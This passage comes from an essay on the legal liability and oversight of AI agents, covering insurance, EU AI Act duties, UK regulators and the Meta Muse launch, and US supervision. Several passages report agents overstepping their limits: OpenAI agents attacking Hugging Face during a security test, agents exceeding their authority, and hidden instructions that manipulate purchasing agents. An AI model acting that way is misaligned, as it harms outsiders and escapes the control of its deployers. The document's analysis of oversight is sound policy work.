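A company with $50,000 cannot pay $80,000 in claims. If the purchasing company from the first example had only $50,000, it would go bankrupt with or without automated checks, so it would skip the checks. The law could require it to leave a deposit. The company is better off with the checks once it and its investors have more than $110,000 at stake, so a deposit of a little over $60,000 on top of its $50,000 is enough. At 5% interest, tying up that deposit costs about $3,000 a year.

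Deposits work much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a start-up with $50,000 sells an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $10,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $25,000 of harm a year, more than it costs. But because the start-up can lose only $50,000, the safeguard would reduce its own average loss by just $250 a year. The start-up would need about $2 million at stake for the safeguard to be worth buying. The interest on a deposit that large would cost around $100,000 a year, twice the average annual harm without the safeguard.

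Compulsory insurance is cheaper here. An insurer that covered the full $5 million and based its premium only on expected losses would charge $50,000 a year without the safeguard and $25,000 with it. The start-up would then buy the safeguard. In effect, the insurer becomes a monitor with its own money at risk, but it has to be able to verify that the safeguard is running. If it charges everyone the same, an insured start-up has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

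Insurers also rely on their customers' accidents happening at different times. With 1,000 such start-ups and independent failures, an insurer would pay about ten claims a year, or $50 million, which the premiums would cover. If all 1,000 agents ran on one model and one flaw affected them all, it might pay nothing for decades and then owe $5 billion at once. The insurer would need to limit how many customers use the same model, or share the risk with other insurers or the state. Companies may have little cover now. Collard, who works for a security firm, warns that existing policies might not pay for an "autonomous error" because they cover conventional hacking.

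Requirements like these depend on a definition of what counts as one agent. A purchasing company might run 500 copies of one model under ten sets of instructions, and each copy might create helpers that exist for a few seconds. If the law required a $60,000 deposit per agent, the company could owe $60,000 or $30 million, depending on whether the copies count as one agent. If each copy counted separately under a rule that suspends an agent after three violations, all 500 could commit two violations without being suspended. But if all copies of the underlying model counted as one agent, a suspension would also stop other companies' agents that had committed no violations. *How to Count AIs*, a forthcoming law article that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, is devoted to this problem.

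The law can group copies of an AI agent differently for different purposes. Deposits and insurance should depend on the legal owner's total activity, so that splitting an agent into more copies doesn't change the amount required. A suspension should cover every copy that shares the fault. If a bad instruction caused the violation, the suspension should cover every copy with that instruction, and if the model caused it, every copy of the model that does similar work.

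Even a well-designed liability rule works only if a victim knows about the harm and can sue. The workers in the glove factory are unlikely to bring a case against a hospital abroad, so public authorities have to supervise deployers as well.

### Britain's four regulators

British regulators hold that an AI agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce*, 2026). The four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) took this position on 30 October 2026 in a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the data-protection regulator, the ICO; and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

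The statement covers personal agents that buy things and deal with businesses for consumers. The regulators welcome them but want businesses to consider:

- how consumers will know when an agent is acting for them;
- how consumers give it permission;
- how the business discloses any commercial interests that influence the agent's recommendations;
- who is responsible if something goes wrong;
- how consumers can put it right.

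The statement doesn't create new law, and the regulators put the question of responsibility to businesses. They are firm that deployers can't blame the software, but they don't say how a deployer, a developer and a payment company should share liability.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) states that a business is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built it. The business should test the agent before use, have somebody with suitable experience review its work regularly, and fix problems quickly. For example, a shop that offers extended returns has to check that its refund agent doesn't refuse customers who are still within the extended period.

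The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. Suppose a retailer with a turnover of £50 million saves £400,000 because its agent wrongly refuses refunds. The largest possible fine is £5 million, and compensation would bring the total to £5.4 million. By the deterrence condition, about a 7% chance of paying both would be enough to deter the retailer. The CMA doesn't always impose the maximum, and the chance would have to be higher if the fine were smaller, but large retailers still have a serious reason to monitor their agents.

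This guidance concerns agents that a business uses to deal with its customers. It doesn't settle who pays when a consumer's own assistant misunderstands an instruction. That question became practical on 24 November, when Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain. According to Media Drum World, the CMA had made Meta change its terms to require "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. That is close to a negligence standard, and Meta also acknowledges in the terms that Muse may be inaccurate or fail to complete an action as intended. A customer who receives the wrong order might therefore have to show that Meta was careless. It is also unclear whether the legal protection for British credit-card purchases between £100 and £30,000 applies when someone buys through an AI platform.

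Much of the supervision of Muse depends on Meta's cooperation. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports that the ICO can examine Muse more closely because Meta agreed to a voluntary reporting scheme. But Media Drum World reports that Meta declined when the FCA suggested a joint test before the launch. Days earlier, another agent in the FCA's testing programme had bought nine pizzas under a spending limit agreed with Lloyds Bank. Muse pays with the customer's card, which has no such limit built in.

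The FCA has stronger powers if an agent provides financial services. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA has warned companies they can't escape financial regulation by calling themselves technology providers. Muse initially can't read bank statements or give personalised financial guidance in Britain, though it can in the United States. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, senior managers at regulated firms remain responsible for systems bought from other companies, and the FCA has asked firms to consider what liabilities they might take on by accepting payments from agents.

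An update to an agent can also create new legal duties for its provider. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains household spending and later starts to recommend loans. Its provider might then need authorisation as a credit broker. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators said they expect firms to check that product changes comply with the law, as well as the original launch. A retailer that lets an outside agent look up orders should have a contract that bars the supplier from adding a refund function without the retailer's permission.

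### The EU AI Act

The EU has a law written specifically for AI, but legislators drafted it before agents were widely used. It assigns duties by role to developers of general-purpose models, "providers" that turn models into finished systems, and deployers. One company can have several of these roles.

| Role | Main duties on monitoring | Main supervisor | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Since August 2025 |
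| Provider of a high-risk system | Make human oversight possible, report serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also developed the model | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff, suspend use if serious risks appear | National authorities | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

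Systemic risk here means risk from the most capable models that could have large effects across the EU. The AI Office has been able to enforce developers' duties since August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses in areas such as education were due to start at the same time, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In June the EU postponed both, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that deploys an agent in Europe today therefore has few duties under the parts of the Act that deal most directly with oversight, though consumer and data-protection law still apply.

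Many agents will stay outside those parts even in 2028. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or belongs to one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that buys gloves wouldn't normally count. An agent that helps decide who gets a place on a training course probably would, but Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Providers usually classify their own systems, and they save money by choosing the lighter category.

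Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's other material shows that people could foreseeably use the agent for high-risk purposes.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the Act's requirements for providers and those for deployers. A provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and must either build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. But the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry out complex measures. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it when a serious risk appears. If the provider specified that two people should approve every large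 payment, a deployer might argue that it had met its duty with less, which would leave the weaker duty with the party closest to the agent's actions.

The provider must help deployers detect faults, but the model's developer doesn't have to give the provider enough detail about the model to do this well. An amendment adopted in June 2026 helps only when a company adapts an existing system to a high-risk use. That company takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider has to supply documents, information about known faults and access for testing. However, the original provider owes none of this if it clearly stated that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, which gives cautious providers a reason to include that statement in every contract.

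The "stop" button also has limits. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act assumes people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and stop it in a safe state. Once an agent has paid a fraudulent supplier, stopping it does not restore a safe state. This is a fair criticism of relying on the button alone, but it also supports blocking such payments beforehand, which a provider could include among its oversight measures.

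Reporting is hardest when several agents are involved. Developers and providers must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their model or system. If one company's agent chose a product and another's paid for it, each company may hold only part of the evidence needed to show that link. Providers must also investigate the incident, but no rule specifically requires providers of high-risk systems to send the authority their results.

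Supervisory authority is also split. Suppose a German hospital uses an agent from a French provider that runs on an American model. German or French authorities would supervise the agent, while the AI Office would supervise the model. If the American company had also built the agent, the AI Office would take over most of the agent's supervision, but it would still need national authorities for coercive measures such as entering premises. Gardhouse and colleagues fear that these divisions will delay intervention.

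They also argue that supervising agents effectively requires technical expertise and investment that governments currently struggle to provide. Industry therefore supplies much of the detail. The voluntary code for general-purpose models, which 24 developers have signed (Meta has not), lets companies choose the safeguards they consider appropriate. It mentions measures such as identifying agents and monitoring incidents, but doesn't require signatories to adopt any particular one.

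British regulators are trying to use AI to help their staff cover more work. Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA is building tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms, which come under its money-laundering supervision in 2028. Visiting each firm for one day would take 273 inspectors a full year, assuming 220 working days each. Another FCA tool will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report market transactions. If it wrongly flagged 2% of them each month, staff would have to clear 180 firms a month, which would reduce the time the tool saved. The CMA plans to use agents to detect harm to consumers, and its bid-rigging tool already searches public tenders for suspicious patterns.

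### The United States

American supervision of agents is most developed in finance, where firms have long had to supervise their employees. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, and the federal banking agencies increasingly expect firms to address unauthorised actions by AI agents and poor supervision of them, according to Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton. They recommend that a bank treat an agent somewhat like an employee. The bank should, in their view, distinguish what the agent can technically access from what it is authorised to do, test it under realistic and hostile conditions, and restrict, retrain or retire it if it exceeds its authority.

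They add that good controls also help a firm show it behaved responsibly if an agent later misbehaves. This gives firms a strong incentive to adopt controls where liability depends on negligence, but it can also encourage paperwork. A bank with 50 pages of policy may look more careful than one whose agent can't make large transfers. Supervisors should ask for the results of the hostile tests, which are harder to produce for show.

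Congress has not settled who is liable for what agents do. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner was preparing what could be the first federal framework for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026). The draft concerned the confidentiality of users' information and whether companies such as Meta and Google could obstruct other services' agents. It might let someone send an outside agent to buy from Facebook Marketplace, for example. These provisions would matter for competition, but they wouldn't determine who pays if that agent bought the wrong thing.

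The federal government has instead obtained voluntary commitments from developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may begin without a common standard to audit against. Because the companies hire their own auditors, an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Having a public body assign auditors at random would remove much of that incentive. The audits also don't cover the thousands of firms that deploy agents built on these companies' models.

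California sued OpenAI on 16 November over July's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents carried out during a security test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). It is established that the attack happened, and OpenAI has called it a "warning shot". The court has yet to decide whether the company's safeguards were legally inadequate and whether it should have foreseen the attack. METR's investigation of the agents' behaviour is useful evidence but not a legal finding about the company.

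The case could matter to every developer because it concerns a test run before any customer had deployed the agents. If California wins on the ground it alleges, developers will have to treat testing as something that can injure outsiders. If it loses, legislators will know more clearly what existing law doesn't cover.

### Existing law or new rules for agents

The CMA opposes sweeping new rules for now because they might be "heavy-handed", according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*. A large advantage of existing law is that it already applies. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible without a statute on chatbots, and the CMA can fine a retailer for its agent's misleading claims just as it would for an employee's. Rules for a new technology also become outdated quickly. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its high-risk duties will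 begin more than three years later and apply to a kind of system that legislators barely had in mind.

Regulators can fill some of the gaps with guidance. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, acknowledges that agents raise new questions about data protection, for instance because an agent's access to data can change while it works. The ICO plans to publish guidance on these questions in spring 2027.

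But guidance can't supply a rule that the law lacks. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the European think tank CERRE, law professor Christoph Busch argues that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchase. Consumers must explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, and it is unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. The law protects people from manipulative website design but gives their agents no equivalent protection from hidden instructions. It also doesn't make clear how losses should be divided among the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller.

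Busch thinks waiting is now riskier than acting too early, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had come to dominate them. This comparison supports early rules on access and competition more than early rules in general. Courts can settle many liability questions case by case, but a consumer who loses £60 on a wrong order won't sue. The consumer will usually bear the loss, and the provider will have little reason to improve its agent.

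A narrow default rule could fix this without a new code for all AI. Suppose someone authorises an agent to spend up to £50 on a toaster. If the agent buys one for £80, its provider should refund the customer, since it could easily have enforced the limit. If the agent buys a working toaster for £45 that the customer dislikes, the customer should bear the cost of returning it. If the toaster doesn't work, the seller should pay, as it would in any other sale. The provider would have to keep a signed record of the limit, and if it couldn't produce one, the law could presume the customer's account was correct.

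The same approach suits business agents that could cause more damage than their owners can pay for. Legislators could require insurance above a certain volume of transactions and leave everything else to existing contract, consumer protection and negligence law. A start-up whose agents spend $40 million for other people would then have to find an insurer willing to examine them, but a hospital that spends $40,000 on gloves through one agent would not.
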